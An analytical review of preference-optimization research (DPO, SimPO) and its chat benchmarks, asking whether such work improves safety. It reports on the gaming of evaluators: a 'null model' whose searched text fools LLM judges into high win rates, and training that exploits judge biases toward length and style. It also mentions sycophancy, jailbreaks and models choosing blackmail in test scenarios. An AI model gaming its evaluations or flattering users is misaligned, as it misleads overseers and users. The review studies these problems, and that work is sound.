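The first part represents the general quality of the two models, the middle part represents the difference in length (divided by its standard deviation), and the last represents how hard the instruction is. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted win probability with the middle part set to zero. If a model's advantage on some instruction is 0.4 and all of it comes from length, the predicted win probability falls from σ(0.4), or 60%, to 50%.

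With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer together than before. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Most DPO papers that use AlpacaEval 2 report the length-controlled figure as their main result, which is to their credit because writing longer answers is otherwise an easy way to raise a score.

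Arena-Hard has harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) chose them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. They removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with a low average. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

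The judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because LLM judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies DPO, converts the ratings into scores.

None of the seven qualities concerns safety, and Li and colleagues also removed offensive content from the final set. Removing it is reasonable when publishing a dataset, but it makes Arena-Hard a poor test of how a model handles harmful requests.

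MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answers to each question and its follow-up, and the score is the average of the 160 grades.

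The same paper supplied much of the case for trusting an LLM judge at all. The researchers compared GPT-4 with 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, and found that it agreed with them on 85% of comparisons where neither side called a tie. The humans agreed with each other on 81%. (With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%.)

But agreement approached 100% only when one model was much better than the other, and it dropped to about 70% when they were close, compared with 50% by chance. DPO papers mostly compare close models, since they train copies of one model on the same pairs and change only the loss. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena has the same limitation because it comes from ranking models as far apart as GPT-4 and small open chatbots. An LLM judge can still detect a small average difference over 805 instructions, but the usual agreement figures overstate how certain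 we can be that people would see the same difference.

### SimPO's scores

SimPO beat ordinary DPO in all four settings on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: start → DPO → SimPO | Arena-Hard: start → DPO → SimPO | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge: start → DPO → SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 8.4 → 15.1 → 21.5 | 1.3 → 10.4 → 16.6 | 6.3 → 7.3 → 7.3 |
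| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 → 26.8 → 32.1 | 12.6 → 16.3 → 21.0 | 7.5 → 7.6 → 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 6.2 → 18.2 → 22.0 | 3.3 → 15.9 → 23.4 | 6.6 → 7.7 → 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 → 40.3 → 44.7 | 22.3 → 32.6 → 33.8 | 8.1 → 8.0 → 8.0 |

"Start" is the model before preference optimization. The gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 range from 3.8 to 6.4 points. In the Mistral Base setting, where the standard deviation of a score was about one point, the gain is too large to attribute to chance. The 1.2-point gain on Arena-Hard in the last row might well be noise.

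On MT-Bench, SimPO and DPO tied every time. Meng and colleagues blame the benchmark, and they are probably right. Li and colleagues tested how often each benchmark could confidently tell two models apart, using 20 leading models. MT-Bench managed it for 23% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2 for 83% and Arena-Hard for 87%. (They designed Arena-Hard, so they had a stake in the outcome, but Meng and colleagues had no such stake and noticed the same weakness.)

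The SimPO paper compares DPO with seven methods besides SimPO, each in four settings. In these 28 comparisons, the other methods beat DPO's length-controlled win rate only three times, each time with R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty. IPO, KTO and ORPO lost to DPO in every setting. These results come from a group promoting a competing method, and another group might tune the methods differently. Still, if the results are even roughly right, much of the work on new losses achieved little by its own standard.

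Meng and colleagues got the most striking result, with Gemma 2 9B. They trained it with SimPO on pairs chosen by a stronger reward model, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.0% on the same leaderboard, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, scored 40.5%. People also preferred the trained Gemma to the original on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. It moved up from 36th to 25th and became the best model with under 10 billion parameters. But voters seem unlikely to have preferred it to GPT-4 Turbo by anything close to its 17-point lead on AlpacaEval 2, although the two leaderboards don't list the same models.

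### Tests outside chat

Meng and colleagues also tested all their models on six older tests with fixed answers. Five measure knowledge, reasoning or language understanding. The sixth, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and is the closest thing to a safety test in the paper.

TruthfulQA scores mostly rose. SimPO took Llama 3 8B Base from 45.3 to 59.5 and the Instruct version from 51.7 to 60.7. The paper says that preference optimization improved truthfulness "consistently", which is slightly too strong, since three of the nine methods, including DPO, lowered Mistral Instruct's score by about a point or less. The researchers were surprised by the improvement and guessed that UltraFeedback contains examples that reward truthfulness, which fits the dataset's grading criteria.

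On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 68.7 to 49.8 after DPO and to 50.7 after SimPO. A reader who looked only at the chat benchmarks, where the model improved a great deal, would have missed this loss of over a quarter of its maths score. Some methods did better, and ORPO raised the score of both Base models. Meng and colleagues reported the drop in an appendix and listed it among SimPO's limitations.

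None of these tests covers harmful requests, privacy or deception, though suitable material was available. The SimPO paper mentions two resources published in 2023 that later work could use, BeaverTails (a dataset of human preferences for safety training) and DecodingTrust (a broad set of trustworthiness tests).

### How far does "most" reach?

The SimPO paper reports full results on three chat benchmarks and six other tests, plus a ranking from Chatbot Arena. Of these ten measures, one concerns honesty and none concerns harm. This is only one paper, though an influential one, so the count can't give a percentage for the field.

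The same three benchmarks continued to appear after SimPO. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small helper network to decide which prompts in an existing dataset need fresh answers from the model. Their abstract supports this approach with better results than earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and a 42% saving in the cost of labelling new answers. They also describe a possible extension that would weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately.

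Some papers don't fit the pattern. MDPO, for instance, aims to improve mathematical reasoning, so a chat benchmark would be a strange choice for its main test. But this does little to support counting the research as safety work, because better maths is even more clearly a capability gain than better chat.

Researchers on all sides of the question describe the three benchmarks as standard. Meng and colleagues call them widely adopted, and so do people who have shown how to cheat on them. That is decent evidence that the protocol is common, but none of these papers counted how many studies use it. The survey by Liu and colleagues doesn't provide a total either, because its taxonomy sorts methods by which part of the DPO loss they change, not by whether anyone checked the trained model for harmful behaviour.

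It seems safe to say that most papers proposing preference optimization methods measured chat quality first, but the claim that most measured nothing else is a guess. Testing these claims properly would require drawing a random sample of such papers and recording every evaluation in each, including those in the appendices, since a quick count of abstracts would have missed SimPO's TruthfulQA results.

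### Winning without answering

A chat benchmark is only useful if a high score requires good answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using what they call a null model, a few lines of code that return the same text whatever the question.

The researchers first tried programs that always gave the same reply, either "Pick me!" or a claim to be accurate, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. They then wrote a text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, and improved it by automatic search. They did this without using the benchmark's questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have stopped them.

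| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction even raised the cheat's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the constant text was short and the correction compensates for judges undervaluing short answers.

The scores of SimPO and other honest participants are still informative about which answers GPT-4 prefers. DPO does not produce strings like the null model's by accident, and anyone who read those strings would spot the trick immediately. But the experiment shows that a high win rate is not sufficient evidence of good answers, particularly when nobody has read them.

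A milder version of the problem is more relevant to DPO papers. Researchers who train a model, check its win rate, adjust the settings and train again are selecting for whatever the judge scores highly, even if they never intend to cheat. Dubois and colleagues found something like this with length. When they corrected for it, the open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most places in the ranking, as one would expect if developers had been exploiting, perhaps unknowingly, the judge's bias toward long answers. Length control dealt with that bias, but the null model showed that others remained. Zheng, Pang and colleagues called for anti-cheating mechanisms and published their code so that people could build them.

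### Why so many groups chose these tests

Cost explains a lot about why papers used these benchmarks. At the prices that Li and colleagues give, running one model through all three costs about $40. The main comparison in the SimPO paper has ten models in each of four settings, so the judging would have cost roughly $1,600. By contrast, writing 500 questions for GPQA, a science test, cost over $120,000. Speed matters too, since a new model can wait weeks or months for enough human votes on Chatbot Arena. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines ideas from several DPO variants, describes the original AlpacaEval as "fast, cheap, replicable", and adds that its designers had validated it against 20,000 human annotations. A graduate student can use it to find out within hours whether an idea worked.

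Another reason is comparability. Once several papers have used the same starting models, data and benchmarks, the next group can put its result in the same table, which gives later groups more reason to use them too. Meng and colleagues explicitly encouraged others to adopt their settings for this purpose. A group that used its own safety test would have to retrain and test all the rival methods to have anything to compare its result with.

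Peer review probably has the same effect. A reviewer who knows the standard benchmarks will notice if one is missing, and is less likely to ask for a test that no competing paper has run. This is a guess about how reviewers behave, but it would help explain why MT-Bench is still in use after two groups found that it barely distinguishes between the methods.

Publicity is another reason to report win rates. Zheng, Pang and colleagues say that high win rates on these benchmarks can bring "significant promotional benefits" for a newly released model. They were writing about cheating, but the same incentive affects an honest group deciding which number to put in the abstract. A 9-billion-parameter model that outscores GPT-4 Turbo probably attracts more attention than one that refuses 3% more harmful requests than last month's model.

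A group that cared a good deal about safety could still have published the usual table for any of these reasons.

### The researchers' reply

People who work on these methods can fairly answer that the methods are meant to improve general answer quality. Meng and colleagues write that they designed SimPO to improve output quality, that it does not explicitly consider safety and honesty, and that UltraFeedback mostly concerns helpfulness. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their MT-Bench paper "largely neglects safety", but they expected that others could measure honesty and harmlessness by giving a similar judge different instructions.

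The benchmarks also separated usable assistants from raw language models, which older tests of knowledge could hardly do. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only about 3,000 good conversations. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while its MT-Bench score more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95. The training had taught the model to respond in a way that people (or at least GPT-4) preferred, which MMLU does not measure.

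A stronger form of the reply is that the loss is the same whatever the preferences are about. If SimPO learns preferences about helpfulness more accurately than DPO does, it should also learn preferences about harm more accurately, given suitable pairs, which someone else can supply. On this view, method papers need not all include safety tests, just as people who improve a statistical technique need not all use it to cure a disease.

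The analogy is reasonable up to a point, but whether an improvement carries over from one kind of preference to another has to be tested. In the SimPO paper, the same training that improved chat scores made models worse at maths. One explanation that Meng and colleagues consider is likelihood displacement, which is especially harmful when the answers differ by a single token, as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 do. A group that wanted to claim a better method for safety training would need at least one run on safety data.

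Most method papers don't make this claim in their results; it tends to appear in their introductions. The SimPO paper opens by saying that learning from human feedback is crucial for aligning models with human values and for "ensuring they are helpful, honest, and harmless", and Yang and colleagues begin theirs in almost the same words. In Appendix A, the SimPO paper states that the method does not explicitly consider safety or honesty.

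## Does a better chat score mean a safer model?

Papers that propose preference optimization methods usually report a chat score and often include little about safety. This would be a minor omission if models that score well with an LLM judge were also usually honest, unbiased and hard to misuse. Three studies from 2024 offer evidence on whether they are. One compared many finished models, and the other two tested models before and after training. All three used models from that time, and the models trained for the studies had at most 8 billion parameters. The results suggest that a better chat score is weak evidence that a model is safer, although each study supports a narrower claim than critics of the DPO literature want to make.

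### Comparing finished models

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether benchmarks that people describe as safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They used 26 chat models, including a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Score every model on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths.
2. Rescale each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that every test counts equally.
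3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

A toy example with three invented models and two ability tests shows how this works:

| Model | Maths | Exam | Capability score | Chat grade | Avoids sycophancy |
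|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 45 | −1.19 | 5.0 | 60 |
| Medium | 40 | 40 | −0.65 | 7.0 | 70 |
| Large | 60 | 65 | 1.85 | 8.0 | 40 |

Small is 1.22 standard deviations below the average in maths and 0.46 below it on the exam. When two tests are positively correlated, the first principal component gives each a weight of 0.71, so Small's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.22 − 0.46) = −1.19. Small does better than Medium on one test and worse on the other, but Medium has the higher combined score.

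The agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The chat grades put the models in the same order as the capability scores, so every $d$ is zero and the correlation is 1, or 100%. On sycophancy, Small and Medium each move by one place and Large moves by two. The squares add up to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −50%. In this toy world, more capable models chat better and flatter more.

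The real results had the same signs. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model (or, for the chat benchmarks, a better-liked one). A negative figure means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral norms) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% |
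| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests (resisting prompts written to get round refusals) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so by comparison MT-Bench looks like one more ability test. The comparison is a little unfair, because the capability score averages out the noise in 12 tests and most things will correlate better with it than with any single test. But other results also suggest that MT-Bench is an ability test. Chat scores rose with the amount of computation used in training, and some of the best base models, which had no chat training, beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

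If the 78.7% and −66.8% figures come from the same 26 models, the correlation between MT-Bench and avoiding sycophancy must be between about −99% and −7%, because three rank correlations on the same models have to be consistent with each other. In that case, models with better MT-Bench scores were more sycophantic on the whole, though perhaps only slightly. The Chatbot Arena figure is lower, so the correlation between Chatbot Arena scores and avoiding sycophancy could be anywhere from −100% to +17%.

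Twenty-six models is a small sample. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%, and models from the same developer aren't really independent. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, by the independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), shows how unstable such figures can be. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 on, among other things, how rarely a model chose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, the correlation between this kind of safety and a measure of knowledge was −44%. When they enlarged the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −16%. An apparent trade-off between two other safety tests, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, disappeared across 18.

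Newer work supports part of what Ren and colleagues found. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collects results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics benchmarks again correlated positively with ability, while scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had a strong negative correlation with it. The findings held in separate analyses of models from before and after October 2024, so the pattern isn't limited to older models.

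*PropensityBench* (2025) provides the most direct later comparison. It measures how likely models are to use dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity or self-replication. Its safety score had a correlation of only about 10% with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). If that holds up, choosing the model users like best is close to choosing at random for this kind of safety.

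Safety may also not be a single property. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to compare nine of the safety benchmarks that do not simply follow capability. Many barely correlated with each other, and only the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. A chat score could therefore correlate positively with one kind of safety and negatively with another.

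None of these correlations shows what DPO does to a single model. Larger models may both chat better and flatter users more, but training with a new loss doesn't make a model larger. The same difficulty appears in Wang and colleagues' figures. When they compared models from the same developer, the correlations between knowledge and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero.

Ren and colleagues considered holding the model constant and comparing only training methods. They thought researchers would not stick to this rule once a benchmark became popular, because anyone could get a better score by using a more capable model. They mention research on image recognition, where safety measures that corrected for ability existed but later papers drifted away from them. This is a good reason to design benchmarks that separate safety from ability. Someone still has to test a model before and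 after a given DPO run to find out whether the run made it safer.

### One model before and after DPO

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They combined 19 existing benchmarks with fixed correct answers, 152,380 questions in all, into SOS-Bench. It groups the benchmarks into instruction-following, safety and "world knowledge", which also includes maths, coding and reasoning.

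They started from three versions of Llama 3 8B. Each had gone through supervised fine-tuning on a different public dataset (Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat). They then trained each version further with DPO on UltraFeedback and compared the scores:

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | Safety | World knowledge | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) |
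| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) |

The chat score rose every time, and for the Tulu model it nearly tripled. Safety barely moved in two of the three runs. The changes in instruction-following are well within the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for each score. The losses in world knowledge are small but larger than chance would explain, at least as far as the choice of questions goes. (The margins don't cover the luck of a single training run.)

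Ren and colleagues found that, across finished models, better chat scores go with more knowledge. In all three DPO runs, however, the chat score went up and knowledge went down, which is a reason not to read that correlation as cause and effect. A higher chat score after DPO need not mean that the model has become more capable or safer.

The Magpie run is the study's best evidence for defenders of preference optimization. Its safety score rose five points, far more than the margin of error, even though UltraFeedback doesn't grade harmlessness. It also had the largest gain in chat score. But the Magpie model began with the lowest safety score, so it had the most room to improve, and after DPO it was still less safe than the Tulu model was before DPO. Three runs are too few to tell whether DPO generally helps models that start with low safety scores or whether something about Magpie's data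 caused the gain.

The UltraChat figure is doubtful because the paper reports two different scores for the model after DPO. In the main results, DPO raised its safety score from 47.9 to 48.5. In an appendix that compares training methods on the same model, DPO lowered the score to 46.8, and 48.5 is the score for IPO. Perhaps a number ended up in the wrong row. Either way, the score changed by about a point or less.

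That appendix covers the DPO variants. Feuer and colleagues trained the UltraChat model with five methods, and all five raised its Arena-Hard score. Only IPO raised safety, by 0.6 points. KTO and R-DPO lowered it by half a point. ORPO lowered it by 4.8 points, although it was the only method that didn't reduce world knowledge. IPO also had the highest chat score, so choosing by chat score alone would have produced the safest of the five models. But ORPO scored higher than KTO on chat, even though its model was more than four points less safe.

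The small changes in the table's safety scores may be weak evidence of whether the models would help someone do harm. The reported margins of error are consistent with an average in which every question counts equally. If Feuer and colleagues calculated the score that way, a single benchmark, BBQ, supplies about 45% of it (58,500 of roughly 129,000 questions). BBQ tests for social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

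Arthur AI, which sells tools for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, sponsored the study and employed some of its authors. It could benefit if developers lost faith in free benchmarks. But Feuer and colleagues published their code and results, and they reported the Magpie gain even though it weakens their argument.

They also looked at how ten earlier papers on preference optimization had tested their methods, and judged that four, including SimPO, reported only LLM-judged benchmarks in the main text. The list is too short and too selective to give a rate for the field, but it suggests that such papers were common, though not the norm.

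### What LLM judges reward

Why would a chat score rise so much when little else improves? Feuer and colleagues suspected the judges. They rewrote the instructions for Arena-Hard's judge so that it had to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before it gave an overall verdict. Then they checked which of the five best predicted that verdict across a set of models, using four different judges from OpenAI and Anthropic:

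| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Style | 99.9% |
| Completeness | 96.3% |
| Correctness | 88.1% |
| Safety | 72.7% |
| Conciseness | 11.4% |

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged their best model's answers. In one version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, such as turning "always" into "never". In other versions, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers to be repetitive, very short or sarcastic without changing any facts. The factual errors lowered the model's score by 13%, while repetitive wording lowered it by 8%, brevity by 63% and sarcasm by 96%.

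The experiments don't quite show that judges give no weight to truth or safety. A judge may pick an answer first and then score it higher on every criterion, as human examiners often do. The style scores would then match the verdict even though style didn't cause it. The judge's instructions also asked for a friendly tone, which partly explains why it marked down sarcasm. And changing one fact is a much smaller edit than rewriting the whole answer.

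The low figure for safety is also easy to explain, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, as one would expect on a benchmark without offensive prompts. Whether the judge or the prompts are at fault, a group could greatly improve its Arena-Hard score without learning anything about safety.

The 13% result is harder to dismiss. The benchmark ranks an assistant that answers every question wrong above one that is rude, even though the wrong answers are worse. A training method that made a model slightly more polished and slightly less accurate would probably raise the model's score, and something close to this happened in the three DPO runs.

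Later studies suggest that the problem persists. Researchers usually decide whether to trust a judge by comparing its choices with public sets of labelled answer pairs. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a program that uses only the surface form of the answers can reproduce 55% to 67% of those labels, compared with 50% for guessing. So a judge can pass part of the usual check by judging appearance alone. The set most resistant to this, RM-Bench, had deliberately paired answers at three levels of style.

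Arena-Hard's designers have since released a second version with a statistical correction for style. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to satisfy an LLM judge and then tested it on this version. The model ranked second among all models on both parts of the benchmark, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. A copy trained with a different judge scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Because both started from the same base model, the choice of judge during training seems to have had a very large effect on the hard-prompts score. That makes the score a questionable measure of quality, and an even more questionable measure of safety.

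### Five tests of trustworthiness

Feuer and colleagues combined their safety results into one number, which can hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) of Harvard University measured five kinds of trustworthiness separately. They used Llama 7B and three models from the open Pythia family, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters.

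They trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen answers in about 100,000 pairs, then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models at every stage, so they could see which step caused a change.

| Property | Test | Change from the original model | Where most of it came from |
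|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Is this action immoral? (983 immoral actions) | 31% fewer misses | Fine-tuning, then PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Do you agree? (1,152 prejudiced statements) | 150% more agreement | Fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | 25% lower accuracy | Fine-tuning |
| Privacy | 1,800 attempts to extract a secret the user had shared | 12% more leaks | PPO or DPO |
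| Toxicity | Finish a sentence that invites offensive language | No clear change | Small effects that cancelled out |

The percentages are relative changes, averaged over all the models and both algorithms. On machine ethics, for instance, the original models failed to recognize 56.8% of the immoral actions. The failure rate fell to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, an average drop of about 31% of the original rate.

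The last column shows that most of the rise in prejudice and the fall in truthfulness appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before PPO or DPO was applied, although training on human preferences gets the blame for both. This suggests that imitating the chosen answers in this dataset caused most of the harm and that preference optimization didn't reverse it. Only the rise in privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO.

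The tests may also have a flaw that affects both the best and the worst result. "Yes" was always the right answer in the ethics test, where every action was immoral, and always the wrong answer in the stereotype test, where every statement was prejudiced. A model that became more likely to say yes would therefore improve on the first and get worse on the second without any change in its values. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the models agreed with more stereotypes because training on helpfulness made them more inclined to agree with users. The same tendency might explain some of the gain in ethics. Adding harmless actions and fair statements to the tests would have shown how much.

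Even a real improvement on the ethics test might be weak evidence that a model is safer. The test came from the ETHICS benchmark, which had an 82.2% correlation with capability among Ren and colleagues' models. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also point out that giving answers that sound ethical is a different ability from spotting a particular wrong action.

The privacy test is narrower than its name suggests. A user told the model a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it in the same conversation. The model revealed it to the person who had supplied it. This seems to test whether the model sticks to an earlier instruction when a later one contradicts it. Failing to do so is a real weakness, particularly if several people share one assistant, but it isn't the same as revealing a stranger's data.

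The truthfulness result conflicts with the SimPO paper, where TruthfulQA scores mostly rose. The studies used different models. The SimPO paper also measured the effect of preference optimization on models that had already been fine-tuned, whereas the 25% figure includes the effect of fine-tuning. The training data differed too, since UltraFeedback includes truthfulness ratings and the HH dataset doesn't. These differences could explain the conflict even if DPO doesn't make models more or less truthful in general.

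Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju expected larger models to show similar trends, reasoning that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy in these respects. This argument is weak because it justifies expecting larger models to have the same problems, but not to react to training in the same way. Llama 7B and the Pythia models date from early 2023 and were much less capable than today's small models.

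Later results on bias are mixed and hard to compare. *Aligning to What?* (2025) examined covert bias, meaning prejudice that shows up in a model's associations even when no group is named. On Llama 3, DPO shifted these associations noticeably less after supervised fine-tuning than when applied directly. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning caused most of the change. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) is closer to the Harvard result. It covers GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Under ordinary prompts, measured toxicity was 31.4% after GRPO training, compared with 17.7% for the instruction-tuned baseline, and stereotyping also got worse. GRPO in this setting rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones, so the result isn't direct evidence about DPO, but it does suggest that a property tends to drift when the training signal leaves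 it out.

### Would different preference pairs help?

All the before-and-after experiments described here used general-purpose preference data. They support the claim that training on such data doesn't reliably make a model safer, but not the broader claim that preference optimization can't do so, since training on other preference pairs might have a different effect.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju ran an automatic toxicity detector over their training data and found that 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones were highly toxic. Fine-tuning made the models slightly more toxic because it trained them to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then made the models slightly less toxic because they learned from the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answers were toxic less often. With cleaner chosen answers and a wider gap between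 the two sets, the second effect might well have outweighed the first.

They also tried to trace the damage to individual training examples. Their method estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one example counted for more during training, without retraining the model. They picked out conversations that looked harmful, and the estimates mostly matched their judgment. They propose that developers could use these scores to remove the worst examples from a dataset. This would be a practical way to get safer models from ordinary preference data, but developers would still need to train on the smaller dataset and run the five tests again.

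*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite approach and adds examples. It keeps a fixed set of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and mixes in varying numbers of artificial pairs that favour protecting private information. It then trains a model on each mixture with DPO and tests it separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and memorized secrets. Only the amount of safety-relevant data changes between runs, which addresses a weakness in the earlier studies. The separate privacy score also covers something a chat benchmark would most likely have missed.

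## Did this research make AI more capable, or bring it sooner?

A paper that doesn't count as safety research may still do little for capabilities. To show that the DPO literature was capabilities research, critics need evidence that it made AI systems more capable or more useful, or that it brought powerful systems sooner. Preference optimization might teach a model knowledge or skills it lacked, or make what it already knew more useful, for example by getting it to answer the question directly. Research can also speed up a whole field by attracting money or giving companies better methods, even if its effect on any one model is small. Published test scores are fairly good evidence of the effects on models, but estimates of the effect on the field are mostly informed guesswork.

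### What the DPO stage added to open models

Companies rarely publish scores from the middle of a model's training, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so readers can see what changed during DPO. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) report scores, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while the institute trained Olmo 3 from scratch. Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first.

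Each cell gives the scores after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order:

| Model | Maths (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval+) | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 |
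| Tülu 3 405B | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 69.8 → 72.9 → 77.2 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 80.8 → 85.7 → 86.7 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 88.2 → 91.4 → 89.9 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
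| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 90.0 → 91.6 → 91.4 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 |

The chat score rose in all seven DPO runs, by 19 to 28 points in the models that answer directly. Maths scores rose by 9 to 15 points in four of those five models but fell in the largest. Coding scores changed by less than five points in every run. (The two families' coding scores aren't comparable, because the Tülu 3 test allows ten attempts at each problem.) Instruction-following improved clearly only in the smallest Tülu model. It got slightly worse in both Think models, though reinforcement learning later more than made up the loss.

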